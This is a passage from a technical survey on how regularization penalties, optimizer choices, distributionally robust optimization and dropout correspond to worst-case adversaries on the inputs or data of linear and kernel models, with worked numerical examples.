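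An appendix to the paper states that for kernels of this type the two adversaries have exactly the same effect, but the example contradicts this. The proof assumes that the features of real inputs come arbitrarily close to every point in feature space, but with a Gaussian kernel these features all have length 1.

### Robustness as an explanation of generalization

Xu and colleagues also claim that robustness is "the reason" regularized support vector machines generalize well. Their proof treats each test point as a perturbed copy of a training point. They divide the input space into small cells and pair test points with training points that share their label and cell. The test error is then at most the average hinge loss, plus ε‖w‖₂, where ε is the distance within each pair, plus the fraction of test points that are unpaired. That fraction goes to zero as the data grow.

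The argument is valid, but it needs an enormous amount of data. Suppose there are ten features between 0 and 1, and paired points must lie within 0.5 of each other. The proof then uses seven cells per feature, or about 565 million cells for the two labels together. Its probability bound does not guarantee that 90 per cent of the points have partners unless there are more than 300 billion training examples. The proof therefore cannot explain why support vector machines often work well with thousands of features and far fewer examples.

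The consistency proof lets the penalty, and with it the adversary's budget, shrink to zero as the data grow, so the result does not concern a fixed attacker. The proof does not use the exact equivalence either, and Xu and colleagues point out that the same reasoning works for any regularized loss that is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Earlier proofs established consistency through algorithmic stability, so robustness is one sufficient explanation among several.

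They also give an example in which robustness in feature space does not help. Their kernel is 1 when two inputs are identical and 0 otherwise. The penalized classifier can fit the training data arbitrarily closely, but it puts every new input in the same class, and its test error stays at 50 per cent. Under this kernel, every pair of distinct inputs is equally far apart, so protection in feature space does not carry over to nearby inputs.

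### The minimum-norm separator

On separable data, the natural measure of robustness is how far the training points can move before one of them crosses the decision boundary. A point stays on the correct side under every change of size ε if its signed score exceeds ε‖w‖\*. The largest safe radius is therefore the smallest signed score divided by ‖w‖\*, which is the margin. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number does not change the margin, so we can scale them to make the smallest signed score 1. The safe radius is then 1/‖w‖\*, so the separator with the smallest ‖w‖\* is the most robust. Faghri and colleagues take this result from work on robust optimization by Ben-Tal and colleagues.

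Suppose the training data are (2, 1) with label +1 and (−2, −1) with label −1, and there is no intercept. The weights must satisfy 2w₁ + w₂ = 1 for both signed scores to be 1. Minimizing each norm gives a different solution.

| Norm of the weights to minimize | Solution | Safe radius in ℓ∞ | Safe radius in ℓ2 | Safe radius in ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | (0.5, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| ℓ2 | (0.4, 0.2) | 1.67 | 2.24 | 2.5 |
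| ℓ∞ | (1/3, 1/3) | 1.5 | 2.12 | 3 |

A penalty leads to the same solutions, but only as its strength goes to zero. Faghri and colleagues use a theorem by Rosset and colleagues, which states that the weights then converge in direction to the maximum-margin separator. So on separable data the weakest penalty gives the most robust boundary, whereas in regression a stronger penalty corresponds to a larger radius. Faghri and colleagues found that adversarial training of linear models reached this separator only when they set the perturbation radius to the largest achievable value. Adversarial training minimizes an average loss, so it can increase the loss on one training point to reduce the loss on the others.

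This kind of robustness depends only on the training points nearest the boundary. Adding the point (0.1, 0.05) with label +1 to the example reduces the largest ℓ2 radius from 2.24 to 0.11, although the best boundary doesn't move.

### Optimizers without a penalty

Training without a penalty also selects a norm. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−signed score)), falls as the signed score rises but never reaches zero. On separable data the weights therefore keep growing, and only their direction, which determines the decision boundary, can converge.

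Steepest descent takes the step that reduces the loss fastest among all steps of a given size. If size is measured by the ℓ2 norm, this is gradient descent, which changes the weights in proportion to the gradient (the list of slopes of the loss). With the ℓ∞ norm it is sign descent, which changes every weight by the same amount. With the ℓ1 norm it is coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the steepest slope. Gunasekar and colleagues proved in 2018, for a closely related exponential loss, that steepest descent converges to the largest margin under the same norm used to measure its steps. If only one separator has that margin, the weights converge to it in direction.

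In the two-point example, the gradient always lies along (2, 1). Gradient descent therefore moves the weights along (2, 1), sign descent along (1, 1) and coordinate descent along (1, 0). These are the directions of the minimum-norm solutions for ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ1, respectively. From the dual-norm pairing, Faghri and colleagues conclude that gradient descent gives the greatest resistance to ℓ2 changes, sign descent to ℓ1 changes and coordinate descent to ℓ∞ changes. On synthetic data with more features than examples, they found that the matching optimizer's advantage grew with the ratio of features to examples.

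The theorem has no separate intercept. A common fix is to add a feature that always equals 1 and treat the intercept as its weight. The implied adversary can then change this constant feature too, which no real attacker can do.

### Linear convolutional networks

The architecture can change the adversary even if the model remains linear. One example is a network that applies one convolution, which slides a list of weights along the input, and then one ordinary linear layer. It still computes a single weighted sum of the inputs. Faghri and colleagues use another theorem by Gunasekar and colleagues to show that gradient descent makes this network maximally robust to an adversary that can change each of the input's Fourier coefficients by at most ε. These coefficients describe the input as a sum of waves of different frequencies.

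A short calculation makes the result plausible. Convolution multiplies Fourier coefficients, so each coefficient p of the combined weights is a product uv of one coefficient from each layer. Gradient descent favors a small sum of squares of the parameters, and for a given p the smallest value of |u|² + |v|² is 2|p|. Summing over frequencies gives twice the ℓ1 norm of the combined weights' Fourier coefficients. The dual of the ℓ1 norm is the ℓ∞ norm, so the corresponding attack is limited in the size of its largest Fourier coefficient.

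The adversary may change each Fourier coefficient by at most ε in size. In a signal with 784 values, it may therefore change one value by 28ε, since this changes every coefficient by ε. Raising all 784 values by ε would exceed the limit, since this changes a single coefficient by 28ε. The theorem assumes filters as long as the input, but short filters are common in practice. For more than two layers, the theorem guarantees only a stationary point, where small changes bring no first-order improvement.

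### Adam

Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. When the gradient changes slowly, this ratio is close to +1 or −1, so Adam behaves like sign descent. On separable data, this leads to the separator whose weights have the smallest ℓ∞ norm, which best resists input changes measured in ℓ1. Papers on optimizers name a margin after the norm of the weights, so their "ℓ∞ margin" is a distance measured in ℓ1.

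Practical versions of Adam add a small constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. As training continues, the gradients shrink far below this constant, the denominator stops changing, and Adam turns into gradient descent. Earlier papers therefore reached opposite conclusions about Adam's limit, finding ℓ∞ without the constant and ℓ2 with it. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) works out when the change happens if every step uses the whole training set.

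They prove that the classifier changes much later than the updates do. By the time the updates start to resemble gradient descent, the weights have grown to about log(1/s) in size, where s is the stability constant. Later movement grows only with the logarithm of the accumulated step sizes, so turning such a large vector takes very long. If the step size falls as 1/√t, reducing s from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ roughly quadruples the time until the updates change and roughly squares the time until the classifier reaches a fixed target close to the ℓ2 solution. If the step size falls as 1/t, the time to reach that target grows exponentially in a power of 1/s.

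Fan and Szepesvári tested constants down to 10⁻¹¹ on eight synthetic datasets with 64 examples and 128 features. With the smallest constant, about 83 per cent of the gap in ℓ2 margin remained when the updates were already almost proportional to the gradient. A user who stops after a realistic number of steps may therefore get a classifier that resists ℓ1 changes, even though training converges to the ℓ2 separator in the limit. The late change can help or hurt accuracy on new data, depending on the dataset.

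Updating on one example at a time, instead of the whole training set, can remove Adam's ℓ∞ bias. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, studied this case with the stability constant set to zero. Adam's denominator then averages the squared gradients of individual examples. These squares stay large even when the gradients cancel in the full sum, so the ratio of numerator to denominator is no longer close to ±1. On data such as (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2, −2), where all features of an example have the same absolute value, the denominator is the same for every weight. Adam then takes rescaled gradient steps, and Baek and colleagues prove that it converges to the ℓ2 separator. For other data, they analyze a simplified version of the algorithm and describe its limit using a norm that depends on the dataset. Signum, which takes the sign of the averaged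 gradient, keeps the ℓ∞ bias at any batch size if it averages over enough steps.

### AdamW

The older way to combine Adam with weight decay adds the squared ℓ2 norm to the loss, so if the optimizer converges, it reaches a stationary point of the ridge-penalized loss. AdamW instead shrinks each weight directly by a small fraction at every step. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, prove that if full-batch AdamW converges, it reaches a stationary point of the original loss under the constraint that no weight exceeds 1/λ in absolute value, where λ is the weight decay factor. If the loss is convex, as in logistic regression, that point minimizes the loss under this constraint.

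The limit of 1/λ on each weight is the size at which decay cancels the largest Adam update. In units of the step size, that update is about 1, and decay shrinks the weight by λ times its size. In a linear model, an ℓ1 change of size ε to the input can therefore move the score by at most ε/λ. With λ = 0.1, changing one feature by 0.2 moves the score by at most 2. Whether "weight decay" corresponds to an ℓ2 or an ℓ1 adversary can thus depend on the optimizer.

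Xie and Li tested the bound on a small transformer. With λ = 1 and λ = 2, the largest weight approached the limits of 1 and 0.5 under several settings of Adam's two averaging rates, but it exceeded them at the default rates of 0.9 and 0.999. Under the theory, this can happen before convergence if λ times the step size is not much smaller than 1 minus the second rate. In the experiment with λ = 1, these two quantities were about 0.003 and 0.001. A smaller λ makes the bound more reliable but also looser. Xie and Li also expect the weights to stay below the limit when the gradients are very noisy.

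### Muon

The optimizer Muon treats the weights of a layer as a matrix. In its ideal form, it steps along the gradient matrix with every nonzero singular value replaced by 1. This is steepest descent in the norm given by the largest singular value. For a linear classifier of matrices, the dual norm is the sum of the singular values, so the implied adversary changes the input by a matrix whose singular values sum to at most ε. If the earlier input (2, 1) is written as a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, gradient descent gives diagonal weights in the ratio 2 to 1, and ideal Muon gives equal weights.

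Computing singular values takes a lot of computation, so practical Muon divides the gradient by its Frobenius norm plus a constant of 10⁻⁷ and then applies a polynomial five times. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) prove in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that, with suitable step sizes, this version converges to the same ℓ2 separator as gradient descent. Once the gradient is far smaller than the constant, the division leaves a matrix close to zero. The polynomial multiplies that matrix by a fixed number, so the step is proportional to the gradient.

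As with Adam, this limit may be out of reach in practice. The default polynomial multiplies very small inputs by 3.4445 per application, or by about 485 after five, so the step becomes proportional to the gradient only when the gradient's norm is well below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Removing the constant might not restore the ideal behavior. With a simpler cubic polynomial applied once, the weights in the diagonal example end up in the ratio 1.57 to 1, which matches neither separator. Wu and colleagues show that Muon can recover the ideal separator if the number of polynomial applications grows with the logarithm of training time.

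### Margins in deep networks

*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends these results to homogeneous networks, in which doubling all the parameters multiplies the output by 2ᴸ. For a network of linear or ReLU layers without intercepts, L is the number of layers. The paper studies step sizes that shrink faster than t^(1/L − 1). If the direction of the parameters converges, Adam without the stability constant reaches a stationary point of the problem of minimizing the largest parameter while keeping all signed scores at 1 or more. Ideal Muon does the same for the largest singular value across all layers.

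Most training uses larger steps than that. In *Watch Your Step* (2026), Gronich and Vardi consider step sizes proportional to t^α. The ℓ∞ result still holds for α up to 1/L − 1/2, under an extra condition on the gradients. This range includes the schedule 1/√t for any network with two or more layers, but a constant step size is outside it for networks with three or more. In that case, the loss falls about as fast as Adam's running average discounts old gradients, so the relative sizes of the denominators settle at values that depend on the course of training. Adam ends up minimizing a weighted ℓ2 norm whose weights differ from run to run. For deep linear networks, Gronich and Vardi prove that no fixed norm describes the outcome for all datasets and starting points.

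Even when the norm is known, a deep network's margin in parameter space is not enough to identify an adversary on its inputs. A linear classifier's parameters are its input weights, but in a deeper network the effect of an input change depends on how the layers combine. Gradient descent favors a small ℓ2 norm of the parameters in both fully connected and convolutional linear networks, but the fully connected network resists ℓ2 changes to the input, while the convolutional network resists changes to the input's Fourier coefficients. In nonlinear networks, sensitivity also varies between inputs, and the optimizer may stop at a stationary point without the largest margin. Identifying the adversary therefore also requires a bound on how much the layers amplify an input change, for example one based on their largest singular values.

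## Penalties that guard against a changed data distribution

A training set of N examples is a distribution with a weight of 1/N on each example. In distributionally robust optimization (DRO), the adversary replaces this distribution with a nearby one. The changes it can make depend on how we measure the distance between distributions. Under the Wasserstein distance, the adversary moves the examples, and moving them farther counts as a larger change. Under an f-divergence, the examples stay where they are and the adversary changes their weights. For example, if a hospital replaces its scanner, every new image differs slightly from the old ones, and reweighting the old images cannot reproduce this. If the hospital starts to see more elderly patients, reweighting the old records may describe the change well.

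### Moving examples at a cost

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance the data must move to turn one into the other. Moving 10 per cent of the data by 3 and leaving the rest in place gives an average of 0.3, and so does moving all of it by 0.3. The Wasserstein ball of radius ε contains every distribution that the adversary can reach by moving the training data an average distance of at most ε. The adversary may also split an example by moving only part of its weight.

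Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, worked out what this adversary can do to a linear classifier with the logistic loss. If the labels are fixed and the inputs can take any value, the worst average loss for any weights is exactly

average logistic loss + ε‖w‖\*

The adversary can raise the average loss by at most ε × ‖w‖\*, because the logistic loss never rises by more than one unit per unit of score. Moving a share p of the data by a distance t therefore adds at most p × t × ‖w‖\* to the average loss, and the products p × t add up to at most ε. To get close to the bound, the adversary moves a tiny share of the data very far. When the score is very negative, the loss rises by almost one unit for each unit the score falls, so nearly all of a long move adds loss at close to the maximum rate.

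Suppose the weights have length 1, every training example has a signed score of 2, and the adversary has an ℓ2 radius of 0.1. The average loss is 0.127 before the attack.

| Share of the data moved | Distance | Rise in the average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 | 0.012 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.019 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.079 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.098 |

The rise approaches but never reaches 0.1 as the share shrinks. A slight drift of all the data, which is the more realistic change, causes only an eighth of the rise that the penalty allows for. If the features have natural limits, as pixels do, the longest moves are impossible and the penalty is only an upper bound on the rise. With no move longer than 10, the worst rise in this example is 0.079.

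Xu and colleagues needed the classes to overlap for the hinge loss, and splitting examples also removes this condition. In the earlier example with a single point at x = 2, an adversary who moves 1 per cent of the point's weight by 50 raises the average loss by 0.49, almost the full penalty of 0.5. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2017) proves that splitting makes no difference if, for every choice of model weights, some training example lies where the loss is steepest. The logistic loss reaches its steepest slope only at infinity, so no dataset meets this condition, and the exact match for logistic regression depends on splitting. *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* (Gao, Chen and Kleywegt, 2017) extends the formula to nonconvex losses whose slope is bounded and approaches its maximum at extreme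 scores.

The same reasoning strengthens the result for kernel classifiers. With a Gaussian kernel, Xu and colleagues' penalized loss was only an upper bound on the worst case in feature space, but it equals the worst case when the adversary can split examples there. It is still only an upper bound when the adversary changes the inputs themselves. For the kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2), that bound holds with the same radius in input space as in feature space, because two inputs are never further apart in feature space than in input space.

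Software for logistic regression often penalizes the squared length of the weights, c‖w‖₂², instead of the length. As in ridge regression, the two penalties give the same family of solutions, and the squared penalty corresponds to a radius of 2c‖w‖₂, where w is the fitted weights. If c = 0.01 and the fitted weights have length 3, the radius is 0.06.

### When labels can change too

The ordinary penalty corresponds to an adversary that cannot change labels. In their 2015 paper, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues point out that this assumes the input determines the label and nobody records a label wrongly. They consider this untenable in most applications, so they let the adversary flip labels, with each unit of weight flipped counting as κ toward the limit on how far it can shift the data distribution.

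Flipping a label turns a signed score of s into −s, which raises the logistic loss by exactly s. A flip uses κ of the adversary's budget, so it raises the loss by s/κ per unit of budget, while moving an input raises it by at most ‖w‖\* per unit. Flipping is the better choice when s/‖w‖\* exceeds κ, meaning the example is on the correct side of the decision boundary and more than κ away from it. If no example is that far on the correct side, the ordinary penalty is still exact, even though κ is finite.

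Suppose nine of ten examples have a signed score of 1 and the tenth has a score of 5. The weight vector has length 1, the radius is 0.1, and flipping a label counts as a move of distance 2. Moving inputs would raise the average loss by at most 0.1. Flipping the whole tenth example would use 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which is twice the radius, so the adversary can flip only half of its probability mass. This raises the average loss by 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. The extra loss therefore depends on the scores as well as the weights, and a very confident prediction adds to it even when the prediction is correct.

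In regression, the penalty can have no effect on small weights if the adversary is able to change the answers as well as the inputs. Gao and colleagues consider an absolute-error loss where changing an answer by one unit uses as much of the adversary's budget ε as moving an input by one unit. The penalty is then ε times the larger of ‖w‖\* and 1. While ‖w‖\* is below 1, the adversary does the most damage by changing the answers, and that damage doesn't depend on the weights. The penalty is therefore constant and doesn't affect the fit until ‖w‖\* exceeds 1.

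### The square-root lasso and smooth losses

Squared error needs a different price for movement. If moving a share p by a distance t costs p × t, an adversary with weights to exploit can make the average squared error as large as it likes. Moving a share p by ε/p adds about ε²‖w‖\*²/p, which grows without limit as p shrinks. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, instead charge p × t², with a total budget of δ. They prove that, if the answers are fixed, the worst mean squared error is exactly

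(√(mean squared error) + √δ ‖w‖\*)²

The adversary's budget limits the root mean square of the distances to √δ. A move of length t changes an error by at most t‖w‖\*, and the root mean square of a sum is at most the sum of the root mean squares, so the adversary can raise the root mean square error by at most √δ‖w‖\*. It reaches this bound by moving each example in proportion to its error, as in ridge regression. With ℓ∞ distances, the penalty is √δ‖w‖₁ and the problem is the square-root lasso with strength √δ.

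For the same weights (1.2, 1.6) and errors of 3 and 4, setting δ = 0.5 gives a worst root mean squared error of 3.54 + 0.71 × 2.8 = 5.52. Multiplying by √2 gives a length of 7.8 for the list of errors, the same as for the lasso's column-wise adversary with a limit of 1. Both adversaries make the same changes to the data. In general, a column limit of ρ over m examples corresponds to √δ = ρ/√m. If the adversary can also change the answers, and the distance is the ℓ∞ norm of the combined change, the square-root lasso's penalty only gains a constant, so the solution stays the same.

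Nonlinear models usually have no exact formula, but Gao and colleagues derive an approximation for smooth losses and a small radius. The resulting penalty is a form of variation regularization. It penalizes how fast the loss changes with the input, measured at each example by the dual norm of the loss's gradient with respect to the input. How these slopes combine across examples depends on how the adversary may divide its budget.

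| Limit on the distances | Approximate penalty |
|---|---|
| their average is at most ε | ε × the steepest slope |
| their root mean square is at most ε | ε × the root mean square of the slopes |
| each is at most ε | ε × the average slope |

In the earlier logistic example, where every signed score is 2, the slope at each training example is 0.119. An adversary who can move each example by 0.1 should add about 0.0119 to the average loss, close to the true 0.0125. This approximation is guaranteed only as the radius goes to zero. If the 0.1 limit applies to the average distance instead, the adversary can use the steepest slope, which is 1 and occurs far from the data, so the penalty is 0.1.

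### Reweighting the examples

An adversary who can only reweight the data gives example i a weight of rᵢ/N instead of 1/N, where the rᵢ are nonnegative and average 1. An f-divergence measures the size of this change as the average of f(rᵢ), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Setting f(r) = (r − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence, and f(r) = r log r gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

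Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, show that the chi-squared adversary leads to a penalty on the standard deviation of the losses. Write ℓᵢ for the loss on example i. Because the changes rᵢ − 1 average zero, the rise in the weighted average loss is

average of (rᵢ − 1)(ℓᵢ − average loss)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the root mean square of the first factor times that of the second. The divergence limit keeps the first at or below √ρ, where ρ is the radius, and the second is the standard deviation of the losses. The worst average loss is therefore at most

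average loss + √ρ × standard deviation of the losses

The adversary reaches this bound by changing each example's weight in proportion to the difference between its loss and the average loss, as long as this makes no weight negative.

Suppose nine examples have a loss of 0.1 and one has a loss of 2.0. The average is 0.29 and the standard deviation is 0.57. With a radius of 0.25, the hard example lies three standard deviations above the average, so its rᵢ is 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5. Its weight rises from 0.10 to 0.25, and the easy examples share the remaining 0.75. The weighted average loss is 0.25 × 2.0 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.575, which equals 0.29 + 0.5 × 0.57. Duchi and Namkoong define the chi-squared divergence with a factor of ½, so this radius is 0.125 in their convention.

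If the losses are the other way round, with nine of 2.0 and one of 0.1, the formula fails. The average is 1.81 and the standard deviation is still 0.57, so the formula gives 2.095, although no example has a loss above 2.0. To reach that value, the adversary would have to give the easy example a negative weight. The most it can do is ignore that example, which gives an average of exactly 2.0. A penalty on the standard deviation can thus punish a model for doing unusually well on one example, whereas lowering a loss never raises the worst case over reweightings. The penalty can also make a convex training problem nonconvex and hard to solve, while the robust version stays convex. For bounded losses that vary enough, Duchi and Namkoong prove that the formula equals the worst case exactly, with high probability, once the dataset is large, if the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

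Other f-divergences give nearly the same penalty when the radius is small, but they treat extreme values differently. *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization* (2025) compares them as ways to estimate an average reward cautiously. With a chi-squared ball, the worst case can give an extremely high reward zero weight, while the form of the KL divergence in that paper leaves every observation some weight. This protects against outliers among high rewards, but when the data are losses, the worst case gives extra weight to the largest values, including any caused by recording errors.

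Reweighting the training examples does not change the average loss of a model that has the same loss on every example. The penalty is therefore close to zero for a flexible model that fits all its training data almost perfectly, even if small changes to the inputs would make it fail.

### When reweighting gives back the ordinary classifier

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, argue that this kind of robustness may achieve nothing in classification. Their simplest result concerns the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. An adversary who can reweight individual examples moves weight from the right predictions to the wrong ones, so for a given radius the worst-case error depends only on the ordinary error. With a chi-squared radius of 0.25, an ordinary error of 10 per cent becomes 25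 per cent in the worst case, and 20 per cent becomes 40 per cent. The classifier with the lowest ordinary error therefore also has the lowest worst-case error, although classifiers tie if the radius is large enough to push their worst-case error to 100 per cent. Apart from such ties, choosing a penalty strength by worst-case error gives the same value as choosing it by ordinary error.

Training uses a smoother loss, such as the logistic loss, so this argument does not settle what training produces. Hu and colleagues prove a second result for such losses, under the strong conditions that the model can represent any function, the true training distribution is known, f is differentiable, and the loss belongs to a class that includes the logistic and hinge losses. DRO then has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution. Suppose an input has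 a positive label 70 per cent of the time. If the model favors the positive label, the negative examples have larger losses, so the adversary gives them more weight. This pulls the score towards zero but not past it, because at zero both labels have the same loss and reweighting them has no effect. The model becomes less confident but still predicts the majority label.

The result is weaker with finite data and a limited model, such as a linear classifier. For models with a single real-valued output, Hu and colleagues show that any stationary point of DRO is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, one that grows faster for badly misclassified examples, as the exponential loss does compared with the logistic loss. DRO can therefore return a different classifier from ordinary training with the original loss. But under mild conditions the steeper loss is still designed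 to find the best classifier for the training distribution, and it makes training more sensitive to outliers. The objection is weaker in regression, where users often train and test with the same loss. A steeper loss can then make the model more robust as measured by that loss, although outliers remain a problem.

Hu and colleagues propose restricting the adversary by making assumptions about the structure of the shift. If the data fall into known groups, the adversary may change the size of each group but not the mix of examples inside it. Suppose 90 per cent of the data belong to group A and 10 per cent to group B. One classifier is wrong on 5 per cent of A and 55 per cent of B, and another is wrong on 12 per cent of each.

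| Error rate | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| On the training distribution | 10% | 12% |
| Worst case, reweighting single examples | 25% | 28% |
| Worst case, reweighting groups | 17.5% | 12% |

Both adversaries have a chi-squared radius of 0.25. The one that can only change group proportions can raise group B's share from 10 to 25 per cent, which hurts only the first classifier. The unrestricted one can put more weight on the second classifier's mistakes in either group, so spreading them evenly across groups gives no protection. Restricting the adversary therefore reverses which classifier is better.

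The restriction helps only if someone knows the relevant groups in advance, and it doesn't protect against changes in the mix of examples within a group. Hanselle and colleagues also cite a result by Slowik and Bottou that a calibrated form of DRO is equivalent to ordinary training on a reweighted mixture of the groups. Practitioners who knew the right weights could therefore get the same model without an adversary.

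### Choosing the radius

One way to choose the radius is to make the ball large enough to contain the true distribution behind the training data. "Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression" (2015) gives such a radius for a Wasserstein ball, at any chosen confidence level, if extreme inputs are rare enough. The worst-case loss over the ball is then an upper bound on the loss on new data from the same distribution. But for large datasets, the radius shrinks only as N^(−1/n), where N is the number of training examples and n is the number of features. With ten features, halving the radius takes 1,024 times as much data.

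Blanchet and colleagues ask for less. They look for the smallest ball that contains, with a chosen confidence, at least one distribution for which the true weights are optimal. This radius shrinks as 1/√N for any fixed number of features. For the square-root lasso with d features, under standard regularity conditions, it leads to a strength of

(π/(π − 2)) × Φ⁻¹(1 − α/(2d)) / √N

where 1 − α is the confidence level and Φ⁻¹ gives the quantiles of the standard normal distribution. With 100 features, 10,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, the strength is about 0.096. With 10,000 features it is still only 0.126. In their experiments this choice predicted about as well as cross-validation, which fits the model repeatedly to compare strengths. The smaller ball comes at a price, because Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues note in their later paper that balls of this size are too small to contain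 the true distribution with constant confidence.

For reweighting, *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016) shows that the smallest and largest average losses over a suitable f-divergence ball form a confidence interval whose coverage is exact in the limit of large samples. The ball's radius sets the confidence level. A 95 per cent interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average, which corresponds to a chi-squared radius of 1.96²/N, or about 3.84/N.

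All these radii measure sampling error, the difference between the training sample and the distribution it came from. They shrink as the sample grows, but the size of a later change in the distribution does not depend on the sample size. With 10,000 examples, the 95 per cent radius is 0.00038, which lets the adversary raise a group's share of the data from 10 to about 10.6 per cent. If the group's share later doubles to 20 per cent, the radius must be 0.11 to cover the change, about 290 times as large. With a million training examples, the statistical radius is 100 times smaller, but the doubling still requires 0.11. Cross-validation on data from the original distribution also fails to account for later changes. Hu and colleagues keep the radius fixed as the data grow because they want protection against a change between training and use, and they contrast this aim with Duchi and Namkoong's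 work.

If the size of the coming shift is known, the radius can match it. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) analyzes this case by setting the radius equal to the Wasserstein distance between the training and target distributions, so that the ball around the training distribution includes the target. But the ball also includes every other distribution at that distance, and some of them are far more harmful. For a linear model with weights (3, −4), adding (0.4, 0.3) to every input leaves the scores unchanged, while adding (0.3, −0.4) raises them all by 2.5. Both shifts have a Wasserstein distance of 0.5, so a penalty based on that distance alone cannot distinguish them. If only the first shift is expected, the penalty adds protection that the model does not need.

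## Dropout and the random loss of features

At each training step, dropout sets each feature of an example to zero with probability δ, independently of the others, and divides the remaining features by 1 − δ so that the average value of each feature stays the same. With δ = 0.5, a feature with value 3 becomes 0 half of the time and 6 the other half. After training, the model receives the unaltered features. Hinton and colleagues introduced the method in 2012 for neural networks, where it can also delete hidden units, the values that a network computes between its input and its output.

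Dropout training minimizes the average loss over random deletions of features. In *Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal*, Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2020) prove that, for a family of models that includes linear and logistic regression, this average is also the worst-case loss in a form of distributionally robust optimization (DRO). The adversary chooses a distribution of noise instead of moving or reweighting the examples.

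### The dropout game

The adversary, whom Blanchet and colleagues call nature, multiplies each feature xⱼ by a random factor ξⱼ. Nature chooses each factor's distribution, but the factor must lie between 0 and 1/(1 − δ), have a mean of 1, and be independent of the other factors, the input and the label. With δ = 0.5, for example, a factor could always equal 1, be spread evenly between 0 and 2, or be 0 or 2 with equal probability. The last option is dropout, which is the worst for the model whatever its weights.

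The proof is short for squared error. The score becomes the sum of the terms wⱼxⱼξⱼ, and its mean is still w·x because each factor ξⱼ has mean 1. The average squared error is therefore (y − w·x)² plus the variance of the score. Since the factors are independent, that variance is the sum of wⱼ²xⱼ² times the variance of ξⱼ, so nature maximizes the average error by making the variance of each factor as large as possible.

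Write b for the upper limit 1/(1 − δ). A factor between 0 and b satisfies ξ² ≤ bξ, so the mean of ξ² is at most b. The variance is the mean of ξ² minus 1, so it is at most b − 1, which equals δ/(1 − δ). Nature reaches this bound only if ξ² = bξ at all times, which means that ξ is always either 0 or b. For the mean to be 1, the factor must then be 0 with probability δ and b with probability 1 − δ, as in dropout. The worst average squared error is exactly

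(y − w·x)² + δ/(1 − δ) × Σ wⱼ²xⱼ²

With δ = 0.5, w = (1, 1) and x = (1, 1), the penalty is 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. Suppose the right answer is 2, so the error without dropout is zero. Dropout turns the input into (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) or (2, 2) with equal probability. The scores are 0, 2, 2 and 4, so the squared errors are 4, 0, 0 and 4, and their average is 2. If each feature were instead multiplied by a factor drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 2, the average would be 0.67.

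The theorem covers generalized linear models, including linear regression, logistic regression and Poisson regression (a method for counts). Their usual losses are convex functions of the score, so if we fix all the factors but one, the loss is a convex function of that factor. Between 0 and b, the loss therefore lies on or below the straight line that joins its values at the two ends. The average height of this line depends only on the factor's mean, which is fixed. Noise that takes only the values 0 and b gives an average loss equal to that height, so no other allowed noise gives a higher average loss. Repeating the argument for each factor in turn shows that dropout is a worst case.

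With dropout, the adversary's best move is the same for every model, whereas in the earlier equivalences it usually depends on the weights. Training therefore does not have to search for an attack, and the adversary gains nothing by seeing the fitted weights before choosing the noise.

### Comparison with ridge regression

Summed over the training set, the dropout penalty for squared error multiplies each wⱼ² by the sum of the squared values of feature j. This is ridge regression on features rescaled to have the same sum of squares, so a feature's units make no difference. For example, a length of 2 metres with a weight of 3 becomes 2,000 millimetres with a weight of 0.003. The product is 6 in both cases, so the dropout penalty at δ = 0.5 stays at 36, while the ridge penalty falls from 9 to 0.000009.

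For logistic regression, the penalty also depends on the model's confidence. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, approximate it by

½ × δ/(1 − δ) × Σ p(1 − p) wⱼ²xⱼ²

where p is the predicted probability of the positive label and the sum runs over all examples and features. In the example with two features, this gives 0.105, close to the true value of 0.114. The penalty does not depend on the label. At a signed score of 2, dropout raises the logistic loss from 0.127 to 0.241, and at −2 it raises it from 2.127 to 2.241. Wager and colleagues use this fact to estimate the penalty from unlabeled data as well.

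A large weight adds nothing to dropout's penalty on examples where its feature is zero, and little on examples where the prediction is confident. Dropout should therefore suit features that are rare but informative, such as distinctive words in a document. Wager and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 50 useful features, each active in 4 per cent of examples, and 1,000 irrelevant features that were always active. With 75 training examples, dropout correctly classified 73 per cent of the test examples that had active useful features, compared with 66 per cent for an ℓ2 penalty. Over all test examples, the figures were 55 and 53 per cent.

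The approximation fails when a confident prediction depends on a single feature. Suppose one word with a weight of 10 gives an email a signed score of 10. At δ = 0.5 the approximate penalty is 0.002, but the true penalty is 0.35, because half of the altered copies lose the word and have no evidence left. If ten words with a weight of 1 each produce the same score, the true penalty is only 0.003. Dropout thus favors rare features when they occur with others that support the same prediction, a qualification Wager and colleagues also make.

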